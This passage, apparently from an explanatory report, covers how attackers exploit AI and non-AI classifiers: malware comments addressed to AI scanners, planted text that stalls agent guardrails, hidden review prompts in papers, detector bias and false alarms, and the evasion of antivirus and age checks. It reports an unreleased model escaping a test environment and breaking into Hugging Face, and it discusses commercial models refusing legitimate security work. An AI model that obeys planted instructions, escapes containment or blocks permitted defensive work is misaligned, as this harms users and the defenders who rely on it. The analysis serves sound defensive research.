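Other attackers copied the comment. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors. The scripts weren't new versions of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple to advanced. The copying shows that the idea spreads easily, which bears on how much detail researchers should publish, but it doesn't show that the comment worked. Attackers may have added it just because it took little effort.

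Planted text can also make malware easier to detect. A language model can only react to text it can read, so other software can read that text too. Talos searches for it. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit with up to 24 filters for finding malware that uses or targets AI, including one that looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit searches information already extracted from files, so analysts don't have to download or run the malware.

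For this reason, Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable. It is detectable in that nothing hides it, but a filter still has to recognise it. Talos could count only the samples its searches found, and the total may be higher if attackers have used wording the filters don't cover.

### When a check never finishes

An attacker can also disable an AI check by overloading it with text. ESET mentions a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can consider at once) before the model reached the malicious script.

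In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler version of this idea against guardrails for AI agents. An agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by browsing websites or editing files. Before each action, a guardrail reads what the agent has seen and decides whether to allow the action. Many guardrails are language models that write out an analysis of the risks before giving a verdict.

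The researchers planted text that resembled part of a guardrail's analysis in material the agent would read. The guardrail treated the text as part of its own task and kept analysing, sometimes in a loop. Across eight models, it wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six earlier methods of overloading language models, tested on one of the eight, increased the length of the output by at most 20%. Those methods mostly tried to distract the model with unrelated puzzles, which a guardrail tends to ignore.

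On a programming task, one planted file raised the time spent on safety checks from about two minutes to almost an hour. In a system where several agents shared a guardrail, a single check took more than 12 minutes, and agents that had never seen the planted text waited about two minutes for their turn.

This text was hard to filter out in advance because it looked like ordinary writing about safety. A widely used detector of planted instructions rated it very unlikely to be an attack. The crude comments in today's malware are therefore easier to detect than the text a skilled attacker could write.

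Zhou and colleagues warn that a more capable guardrail may be worse because it follows the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In one comparison, the text made GPT-4o-mini 28 times slower but made DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model designed for reasoning, only seven times slower.

### Failing open and failing closed

A time limit stops an endless check but leaves the system without a verdict. The system fails open if it counts the unfinished check as a pass, and fails closed if it counts it as a reason to block. A security tool has the same two options when a model refuses to read a file.

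Zhou and colleagues tried both policies on a test shopping site, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the guardrail failed open, it timed out 17 times over ten tasks. In one task, the agent filled in payment details and completed a purchase even though ten of its checks had timed out. When the guardrail failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of the ten tasks, down from five without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely, but they show that an attacker can remove the protection if the guardrail fails open, or stop the agent from working if it fails closed.

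Failing closed causes a similar problem for a tool that scans files. If the tool blocks every file that provokes a refusal, it will also block some harmless ones, such as a collection of dangerous requests that researchers use to test chatbots. Someone could also plant such text in another person's harmless package to get it blocked.

A third option is for the tool to escalate the file by holding it back and passing it to a human analyst or a different kind of scanner. According to BugsToday, the rule is to treat a refusal as a reason to escalate and never as approval.

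A worked example shows how much this changes. Suppose a tool normally misses 10% of malware. An attacker adds text that makes the model refuse 40% of the time and has no effect otherwise. Analysts who receive a refused file miss 5% of malware. The chance that the malware gets through is then:

| Policy | Calculation | Malware that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 0.10 | 10% |
| Refusal counts as a pass | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 | 46% |
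| Refusal leads to a block | 0.60 × 0.10 | 6% |
| Refusal goes to an analyst | 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.10 | 8% |

If a refusal counts as a pass, the planted text makes the malware more than four times as likely to get through. If a refusal instead sends the file to an analyst, the attacker does slightly worse than with no planted text, because the analyst is more careful than the tool. This second result depends on the analysts being at least as good as the tool they replace.

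Escalation still benefits the attacker in some ways. Analysts' time is limited, and an attacker could waste it by submitting many harmless files with the same text. In *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco (2026) also warns that human review may delay an investigation long enough for attackers to achieve their goal. The delay matters most when the malware is already inside an organisation's network. If it has not yet entered, the tool can hold it back until someone has reviewed it.

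Escalation to an analyst also doesn't help when the model follows the planted text, because the tool then reports the file as clean and nothing triggers the escalation. To prevent this, the tool must keep the file separate from the analyst's instructions and treat its text, in Fetterman's words, "as evidence, never as instruction". Today's models can't guarantee that separation, so a clean verdict from a model shouldn't be enough to clear a file. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that AI analysis needs support from other layers, such as tests of how a program behaves when it runs. Planted comments don't affect those tests. Janosik added that some of these layers may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

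### Are stronger safeguards to blame?

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that guardrails built to protect the general public hinder security teams, which increasingly rely on commercial models. These models sometimes refuse to unpack malware or explain how an attack works. According to Cisco Talos, the newest models are better at cyber tasks but have even tighter guardrails. Attackers avoid these refusals by using open-weight models that refuse less often.

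An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, which refused. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead, and the switch delayed its response. Most organisations lack the expertise that let Hugging Face switch on short notice.

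As far as the account shows, no planted text contributed to that refusal. The guardrail interfered with legitimate work by itself, and careful handling of suspicious files might not have prevented it. If models already refuse such work unprompted, an attacker can provoke a refusal more easily. The rising vulnerability of successive Llama Guard versions also suggests this, although it concerns one developer's models and a different kind of attack.

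The opposing view is that the weakness lies in how security teams build their tools. When a guardrail makes a model refuse, the tool treats that refusal as a clean result only if its developers designed it that way or never decided how to handle refusals. Removing the guardrail also wouldn't stop a model from obeying planted text, which the much-copied FRUITSHELL comment relies on. Fetterman's study supports this view, even though it comes from the same research group as the complaint about guardrails. It recommends keeping AI in the analysis and changing how the tools handle text from a file.

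Each side is right about a different kind of damage. When malware slips through after a refusal, the tool's design is mostly at fault, because escalation would have removed most of the attacker's gain. When a refusal delays defenders in an emergency, the guardrail is more to blame, since even a well-designed tool has to wait for whoever takes over. The documented harm so far is delay. Hugging Face lost time, but no named tool is known to have let malware through because of a planted refusal.

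Defenders can reduce the delay without giving up safeguards. Cisco Talos suggests that organisations measure how often their models refuse, and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model they control. Bianco argues that where a guardrail is placed may matter more than what it blocks, and wants security teams to set their own limits on what their AI agents may do. For example, a team could let an agent read any file but not run any.

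A less restricted model would answer more quickly than a human analyst, but it could still obey instructions in the file. If it declares a file clean after another model refused to read it, the refusal is still a reason to suspect the file, and somebody should check it another way before letting it through.

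## How are a detector's false alarms used against people?

Malware authors who provoke a refusal want the false alarm to protect their own files. False alarms can also hurt other people, for example by getting a video removed or an honest student accused of cheating. Sometimes a person sets off the detector on purpose. Other times the detector makes the mistake unprompted, which is misuse only if someone takes advantage of it.

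### Police officers who played pop songs

Platforms such as YouTube and Instagram use software to compare the sound in a video with copyrighted music, and may block the video if there is a match. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that these filters respond to the background music and not to what the video shows. The platform can therefore wrongly treat a video as piracy even when the software identifies the song correctly. Footage of the police doesn't infringe copyright just because an officer is playing Disney songs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana police officers who blasted Disney songs to thwart video recording* (2022).

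In early 2021, police in Beverly Hills played music while Sennett Devermont, a well-known Los Angeles activist, filmed them. Engadget's *LA cops tried using Instagram's copyright filter* mentions at least three such videos, with songs by Sublime and the Beatles. EFF inferred from the timing that the officers probably wanted to trigger Instagram's copyright filter. Law Officer's *Activist Accuses Beverly Hills Police of Playing Music* reports that the police department said it was investigating and did not condone officers playing music while talking with the public.

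Officers elsewhere explained on camera why they were playing music. Outside a courthouse in Oakland in 2021, a sheriff's sergeant played a Taylor Swift song and told protesters, "I'm playing my music so you can't post it on YouTube." KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that a colleague said the sergeant had been referred to internal affairs, and the Los Angeles Times' *Alameda County deputy blares Taylor Swift song during encounter with protesters* (2021) confirms that the authorities opened an investigation. Voice of OC's *Santa Ana Police Try Skirting Public Accountability Using Copyright Infringement Laws* (2022) reports that when a Santa Ana city council member asked an officer in 2022 why the police were playing Disney music, the officer pointed at the person filming and said it would be copyright infringement for him. The officers involved came under investigation.

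The tactic backfired in both places, as the videos stayed online and drew far more attention than they otherwise would have. Vice explains that when YouTube detects a song, it may simply run an advertisement and give the revenue to the copyright holder. The officers still had some reason to expect removal. Platforms had repeatedly removed footage of Black Lives Matter protests over background music, which led researchers at Lumen, a Harvard project that collects takedown requests, to predict that police would use copyright this way (Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction from Lumen Database researchers cited by Vice* (2021)).

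The filter's error would have helped the officers and harmed the person filming and anyone who wanted to see the footage. A more accurate filter would have made the tactic pointless. These cases were therefore attempts to misuse a known failure, even though the officers overestimated how reliably it occurs.

### Mass reporting and dialect

Trolls mass-reported minority creators on TikTok, and a network in Vietnam used the same tactic on Facebook against activists and other critics of the government. Meta announced in December 2021 that it had removed the Vietnamese network. The network's members filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. Some also set up accounts in a target's name and then reported the real account as the fake one. The volume and coordination of the complaints are strong evidence that the members abused the complaints system deliberately.

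Other false alarms come from toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive posts seem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the labels. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in this dialect.

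The problem continued after those classifiers. Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Hate Speech Detection Methods Towards African-American English Expressions*, tested Google's Perspective and the open-source tool Detoxify on posts and transcribed speech. Speakers who used many African American expressions tended to get higher toxicity scores than others talking about nearly the same subject.

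Trolls' complaints about Black users may succeed more often on a platform that relies on such a classifier, though the developers presumably didn't want this bias. This is an inference from the error rates, as neither study looked for people who exploit the bias. Meta did document the mass reporting.

### Essays that look machine-written

Universities use AI-text detectors to find chatbot-written essays that students submit. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-generated text tends to be predictable, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also make a text predictable.

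In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, so a student could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise their work. Simplifying the American essays made the detectors flag more of them.

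Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports this response, along with anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

Later research suggests that the bias depends heavily on the detector and the language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. On texts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After native speakers edited the same manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but another's rose from 19.9% to 27.3%, so better English doesn't always help. The study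 had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays in Czech by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the reverse of the pattern that Liang and colleagues found. A detector that relies on predictability should therefore be less likely to flag the non-native speakers' essays.

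The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT, and both had low false positive rates. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays it labelled "mixed" and verdicts it gave with low confidence. If a university treated these weaker results as evidence of AI use, that decision would cause most of its false accusations. The averages don't show whether the remaining errors fall mainly on second-language writers.

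Flags on permitted uses of AI are a bigger problem. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These flags correctly detected AI use, but if a university allows students to correct their grammar with AI, an accusation of cheating based on such a flag is false. The risk is greater for English learners, who may also use AI to translate. By contrast, more than 96% of the AI-written versions got past both detectors after software had made them sound more human.

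### How many honest students does a 1% error rate accuse?

Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and 100 of them had a chatbot write it. The detector catches 80% of the cheats and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags:

- Cheats: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Honest students: 900 × 0.01 = 9

About one in ten of the 89 flagged students is innocent, even though the detector is wrong about only one honest student in a hundred. The proportion depends on how common cheating is:

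| Cheats (of 1,000 students) | Cheats flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flagged students who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 9.8 | 38% |
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 300 | 240 | 7 | 3% |

The same detector is therefore much weaker evidence against a student in a course where few people cheat. An honest student's risk of being falsely accused also grows with each essay checked. If each student submits ten essays a year and the errors are independent, an honest student has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one false accusation. That would be about 86 of the 900 honest students.

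The 1% is also only an average. If all nine false accusations were made against 180 honest students who write in a second language, the false alarm rate for that group would be 5%.

### A university that kept its detector

In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some students waited months for a decision. Internal documents showed that the university had known of problems with Turnitin's AI detector for more than a year before it stopped using the tool in March 2025.

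The university replied that the number of cases was substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case where the detector was the only evidence. The share of false alarms is unknown, because a dismissal doesn't prove that the student was honest.

Nothing in ABC's account suggests that the university wanted to accuse innocent students. It gained an easy way to look for cheating and would have welcomed a more accurate detector, so this was not misuse by the repair test, although the university was slow to act on what it knew. The students bore most of the burden, because they had to prove that they had written their own work.

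### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also use doubts about AI to discredit genuine photographs and recordings. Once the public knows that AI can produce convincing fakes, a person caught on video can claim that the video is fake. In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

People can also claim that real evidence is fake without using a detector. In 2023, Tesla faced a lawsuit over a fatal crash that happened while its self-driving feature was on. Its lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, though the video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to testify under oath (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *«Είναι AI»*).

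In September 2025, President Trump told reporters that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was "probably AI-generated" (Bennett, 2025). Hours earlier, the White House had told news outlets that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. That remark is unusually direct evidence that a politician sees the benefit of blaming AI, though Trump may have been joking.

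After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify any. Some of the images may well have been fake, but nobody can check the claim without knowing which ones he meant, and it may cast doubt on real footage too.

### Does crying fake work?

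*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test, a set of five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then read a made-up reply in which the politician called the story fake, and others read no reply.

The false claim helped the politician when participants had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, it reduced the share who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. It even worked on supporters of the opposing party. It did better than an apology but not significantly better than a plain denial, so mentioning misinformation may have added little.

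The claim mostly failed when participants had watched a video of the scandal, except in November 2022, when politicians gained some support by blaming their opponents for the supposed fake. The researchers suggest that people had become more aware of deepfakes, or that the recent election had made them more partisan.

A smaller, newer experiment found a clear effect for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people a real clip of an American politician slurring words in a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after a false deepfake claim and 3.0 after an apology. After the false claim, they were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

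The two results don't necessarily conflict. Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology that admitted the scandal. The apology may have lowered the ratings more than the claim raised them. The participants were also mostly students in Germany who were unlikely to know the politicians. Neither study tested whether a detector's verdict makes a false claim more convincing.

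### When a detector backs the false claim

People who want to dismiss a real image can use a detector's false alarm as apparent proof that it is fake. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the company NewsGuard tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of the war in Iran. Ten of the 75 verdicts were false alarms. ScamAI wrongly flagged six photographs, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none.

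The detector that avoided false alarms also missed more fakes. When NewsGuard used AI to change what 15 photographs showed, Sightengine caught only five of the fakes, while AI or Not caught all of them. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools, but anyone who wants a particular verdict can try several detectors and post the result they want.

ScamAI's co-founder acknowledged that false positives happen and said the company could adjust its models to reduce them. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that compression, blur and high contrast can cause errors, and that news images from conflict zones often have these qualities. The tools may therefore be least reliable on conflict images, which are the ones people most want to dispute.

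During the war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to refute rumours that he was dead. Social media users shared a result from the detector Hive that rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and some called this proof of his death. The Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* (2026) reports that other detectors disagreed. PolitiFact matched the café's beams and shelves to earlier footage, and a company that specialises in deepfakes found no sign of AI. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit probably caused the false result, but Hive didn't respond to NewsGuard's questions. Some of the people who shared the result may have believed it, so the false alarm is better documented than the intent to exploit it.

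Chatbots make similar mistakes. When users asked Grok about a real photograph of a strike, it kept answering for hours that the picture was old and called the media reports a hoax. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how people used these answers against the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets.

Some people present technical evidence that no working detector produced. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly proved that photographs of a strike in Tehran were AI-generated. Two experts thought the heatmaps didn't look like real forensic output, and one believed that AI had made the heatmaps. In another case, someone analysed a screenshot of a New York Times photograph, including the Instagram interface around it, and declared the picture fabricated in a thread that got more than 600,000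 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary image compression. Whoever made the heatmaps probably meant to deceive, but the person behind the screenshot analysis may have been incompetent.

These claims often hurt people who have already suffered. After a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed around 170 people, according to the authorities, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but it was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that this forced the victims to prove that the deaths and their grief were real. They also note that Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as fabricated.

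In court, a false claim can be useful even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander might say that a recorded order was made with a cloned voice. The prosecution would presumably have to spend time and money proving that the recording was authentic. Independent records can make that easier. In the Tehran heatmaps case, a second photographer had taken a picture of the same scene seconds later from another position.

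## Why do classifiers stay easy to evade once their weaknesses are known?

Spammers, malware authors and children who want to use adult websites need a classifier to miss them, and they can often achieve this with a trick that has been public for years. Developers can usually block a particular trick, but the next one is harder to block because a classifier relies on cues that tend to go along with a category, and people can change those cues without changing what the classifier is meant to detect.

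### Moving a cake across a decision boundary

A cookery website could use a simple classifier to keep desserts out of its savoury section. The classifier adds up points for certain words in a recipe: 4 for "cake", 3 for "sugar", 2 each for "vanilla" and "honey", and minus 3 each for "onion" and "garlic". It rejects any recipe that scores above 4. A vanilla cake recipe with the words "cake", "sugar" and "vanilla" scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so it is rejected.

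A baker who wants the cake in the savoury section can leave the cake unchanged and add a note that recommends serving it after onion soup and garlic bread, which lowers the score to 3. The baker can also write "sponge" instead of "cake" and call the sugar by its brand name, so that only "vanilla" counts.

The website could respond to the note by giving "onion" and "garlic" no points:

| Recipe | Original score | Score after the patch |
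|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cake | 9, rejected | 9, rejected |
| The same cake with the note | 3, accepted | 9, rejected |
| The same cake with new names | 2, accepted | 2, accepted |
| Onions glazed with sugar and honey | 2, accepted | 5, rejected |

The patch defeats the note but not the new names, and it wrongly rejects an honest recipe for onions.

On a graph with dessert points on the horizontal axis and savoury points on the vertical, the original filter's decision boundary is the line where dessert points exceed savoury points by exactly 4. The filter rejects every recipe to the right of that line. The cake starts at (9, 0). The note moves it up to (9, 6), and the new names move it left to (2, 0). Either move can take it across the line because neither axis measures whether the dish is a cake.

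Real classifiers may use thousands of features instead of six words, and their boundaries are usually curved. Extra features can make a classifier more accurate, but they also give an evader more features to change, and many small changes add up. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, with weights that average 1 in size, shifting each feature by 0.01 in the direction that helps the evader changes the score by 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10. This helps explain how researchers can flip an image classifier's verdict with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

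### One addition that fooled an antivirus program

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. In July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that the product would classify most malware as harmless if someone added a fixed selection of text from a popular computer game, without changing the malicious code. According to Skylight's summary, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

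Cylance found that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

The game's text worked like the onions and garlic in the cake recipe. SC Media traces the weakness to a list of trusted programs that included the game, perhaps because Cylance wanted to prevent false alarms about it. If so, an attempt to reduce false alarms made it easy to get malware past the antivirus.

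Skylight published its findings without first telling Cylance (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*), but it withheld the name of the game. Cylance released a patch three days later. It made the software check for tampering, changed the model so that a few features couldn't dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

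The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's addition and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from other neural networks that people had fooled, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the same held for program files. It advised customers to keep other kinds of protection.

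### Coded language

Evading a toxicity filter takes even less skill, because people can agree on new words. In September 2016, after news that Google's sister company Jigsaw was building software to detect online abuse, users of the message board 4chan began replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies and products, including Google. Readers who knew the code understood the insult. A filter that blocked the new words would also have blocked ordinary posts about the companies.

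In 2018, Tommi Gröndahl and co-authors tested seven published hate speech detectors. Typing errors, altered spacing and irrelevant friendly words could all make the detectors miss hateful text that people could still read easily.

Coded language has since become common on TikTok and other platforms, where users write "unalive" for suicide or killing. Many want to discuss suicide, sex education or abuse without having their posts removed. By the repair test, someone who hides a slur is misusing the filter's failures, but these users aren't. A platform that bans the coded words hurts both groups, and both can invent new words.

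### Age checks and a drawn moustache

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites and some other online services to use "highly effective" age checks. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom, which enforces the Act, counted more than 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025. Most services offered facial age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from a picture or video of their face.

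A face is only a rough guide to age. In 2014, NIST found that the most accurate age-estimation algorithm was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. By October 2024, the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*.

An error of two years still matters a great deal near the age limit. Many services therefore set a "challenge age" above 18 and ask anyone who looks younger to prove their age in another way, for instance with an identity document. If the errors follow a bell curve and average two years in either direction, the choice of threshold has these effects:

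| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who need a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21% | 21% |
| 21 | 2% | 66% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 98% |

Large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* gives a false positive rate of 2.4% for the best algorithm at a challenge age of 25. For a check meant to stop children, these errors are misses. NIST calls them false positives because its test treats "old enough" as the positive result.

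Some children also change the cues on purpose. A mother told the organisation Internet Matters that her 12-year-old son had drawn a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil and the software had accepted him as 15 (Euronews, 2026). The industry's trade body, the AVP Association, replied in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that such stories came only from focus groups, and that a drawn moustache or a cartoon character should not defeat credible liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. This is less convincing for the moustache than for the cartoon character, because a boy with a drawn moustache is still a real person.

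Few children seem to use disguises to get past online age checks. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got past an age check. Among those who had pretended to be someone older, 45% mentioned using a false date of birth, 11% a parent's or relative's identification, and 6% a disguise or altered image. Of all the children surveyed, 37% had chosen a service because it had no age checks.

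The 39% figure includes checks that only ask users to enter a date of birth or tick a box. When Ofcom asked 13- to 17-year-olds about stronger checks, only 5% said they had got around one in the past year, though some may not have wanted to admit it. Ofcom also found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks, so children could use those services without having to evade any age-checking software.

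### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have tried to fool the language models that reviewers use to judge scientific papers. A model that recommends accepting or rejecting a paper acts as a classifier, and, like the tools that read malware, it may obey instructions in the text it examines. In July 2025, Lin found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv that contained instructions, invisible to human readers, to review them favourably (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests that the researchers had copied one another. There were probably more such papers, since authors could delete the instructions before making a paper public.

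Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss hid equivalent instructions in four languages in about 500 papers to test their effect on an AI reviewer. The English, Japanese and Chinese versions changed its scores substantially, but the Arabic version had little or no effect. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

One researcher defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin answers that a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, but these instructions all asked for praise. Nair reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compares the practice to bribing a reviewer. For 2026, ICML listed it among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", in which the organisers reject papers without reviewing them.

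ICML's organisers exploited the same weakness by hiding an instruction in every submitted paper that told any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

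The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at one in 10,000. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. The trap probably caught only the most careless reviewers, because it was easy to avoid and had been public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

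NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used a similar trap in 2026 that caused trouble for honest people. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a reviewer, Sören Auer, rejected a paper after finding the hidden text because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the rejection when he found the same text in a second paper. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who never asked about it may have made the same mistake.

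### What attackers really do

Much research on evasion assumes a sophisticated attacker who computes gradients. A gradient measures how much a classifier's score would change if each feature changed slightly, so the attacker can use it to find which small changes move an input toward the decision boundary fastest. Computing it directly requires access to the model's internals.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simpler methods than computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients. A security company gave them data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese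 and colleagues examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

Attackers can also use expertise instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. They needed 320 and 608 attempts respectively.

This evidence has a gap because the detector had flagged all 9,000 pages as uncertain. The sample would therefore have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, which a skilled attacker would be more likely to produce. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove that real attackers never use gradients.

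Later work agrees but adds little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information they rarely get. The British survey of children measured behaviour more directly and found that false birth dates were far more common than disguises.

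Attackers probably stick to old tricks because these still work and take less effort than sophisticated attacks. The absence of sophisticated attacks therefore doesn't show that classifiers would withstand them.

### What defences cost ordinary users

Most patches only change how the classifier treats one set of cues, so the evader can switch to others. A patch works best when it makes the check depend on something hard to fake. For example, liveness detection can stop a child from passing an age check by holding up a photograph of an adult, whichever photograph the child picks.

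Retraining a classifier on examples of a new trick has this limitation, and it can only happen after the developer has seen the trick. It can also create false alarms when honest people use the same cues. Examples include the glazed onions and people who write about suicide in coded words. Retraining is still worthwhile because it removes the easiest tricks and forces attackers to spend time finding new ones.

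Several layers of checks are harder to evade than one. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam detection passes activity through several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, so a spammer has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of spam, 0.1³, or 0.1%, gets through all three. But if each also blocks 1% of legitimate messages, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The benefit shrinks if the layers depend on the same cues, because one trick may then defeat them all.

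Extra layers can also reduce people's privacy. A 20-year-old who looks too young to pass a face check may have to upload an identity document, which someone can steal. Ofcom mentions a breach at a company that handled age-related appeals for the chat service Discord, which may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents.

Secrecy about the exact model makes gradients harder to compute, but it does little to stop an attacker who guesses. It can also give developers false confidence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine new defences for image classifiers and got around seven of them, in many cases because the defence had made the gradient hard to compute without making the classifier more robust. Secrecy also harms honest users, because if a platform won't explain why it removed a post, its author can't easily correct the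 mistake or contest the removal.

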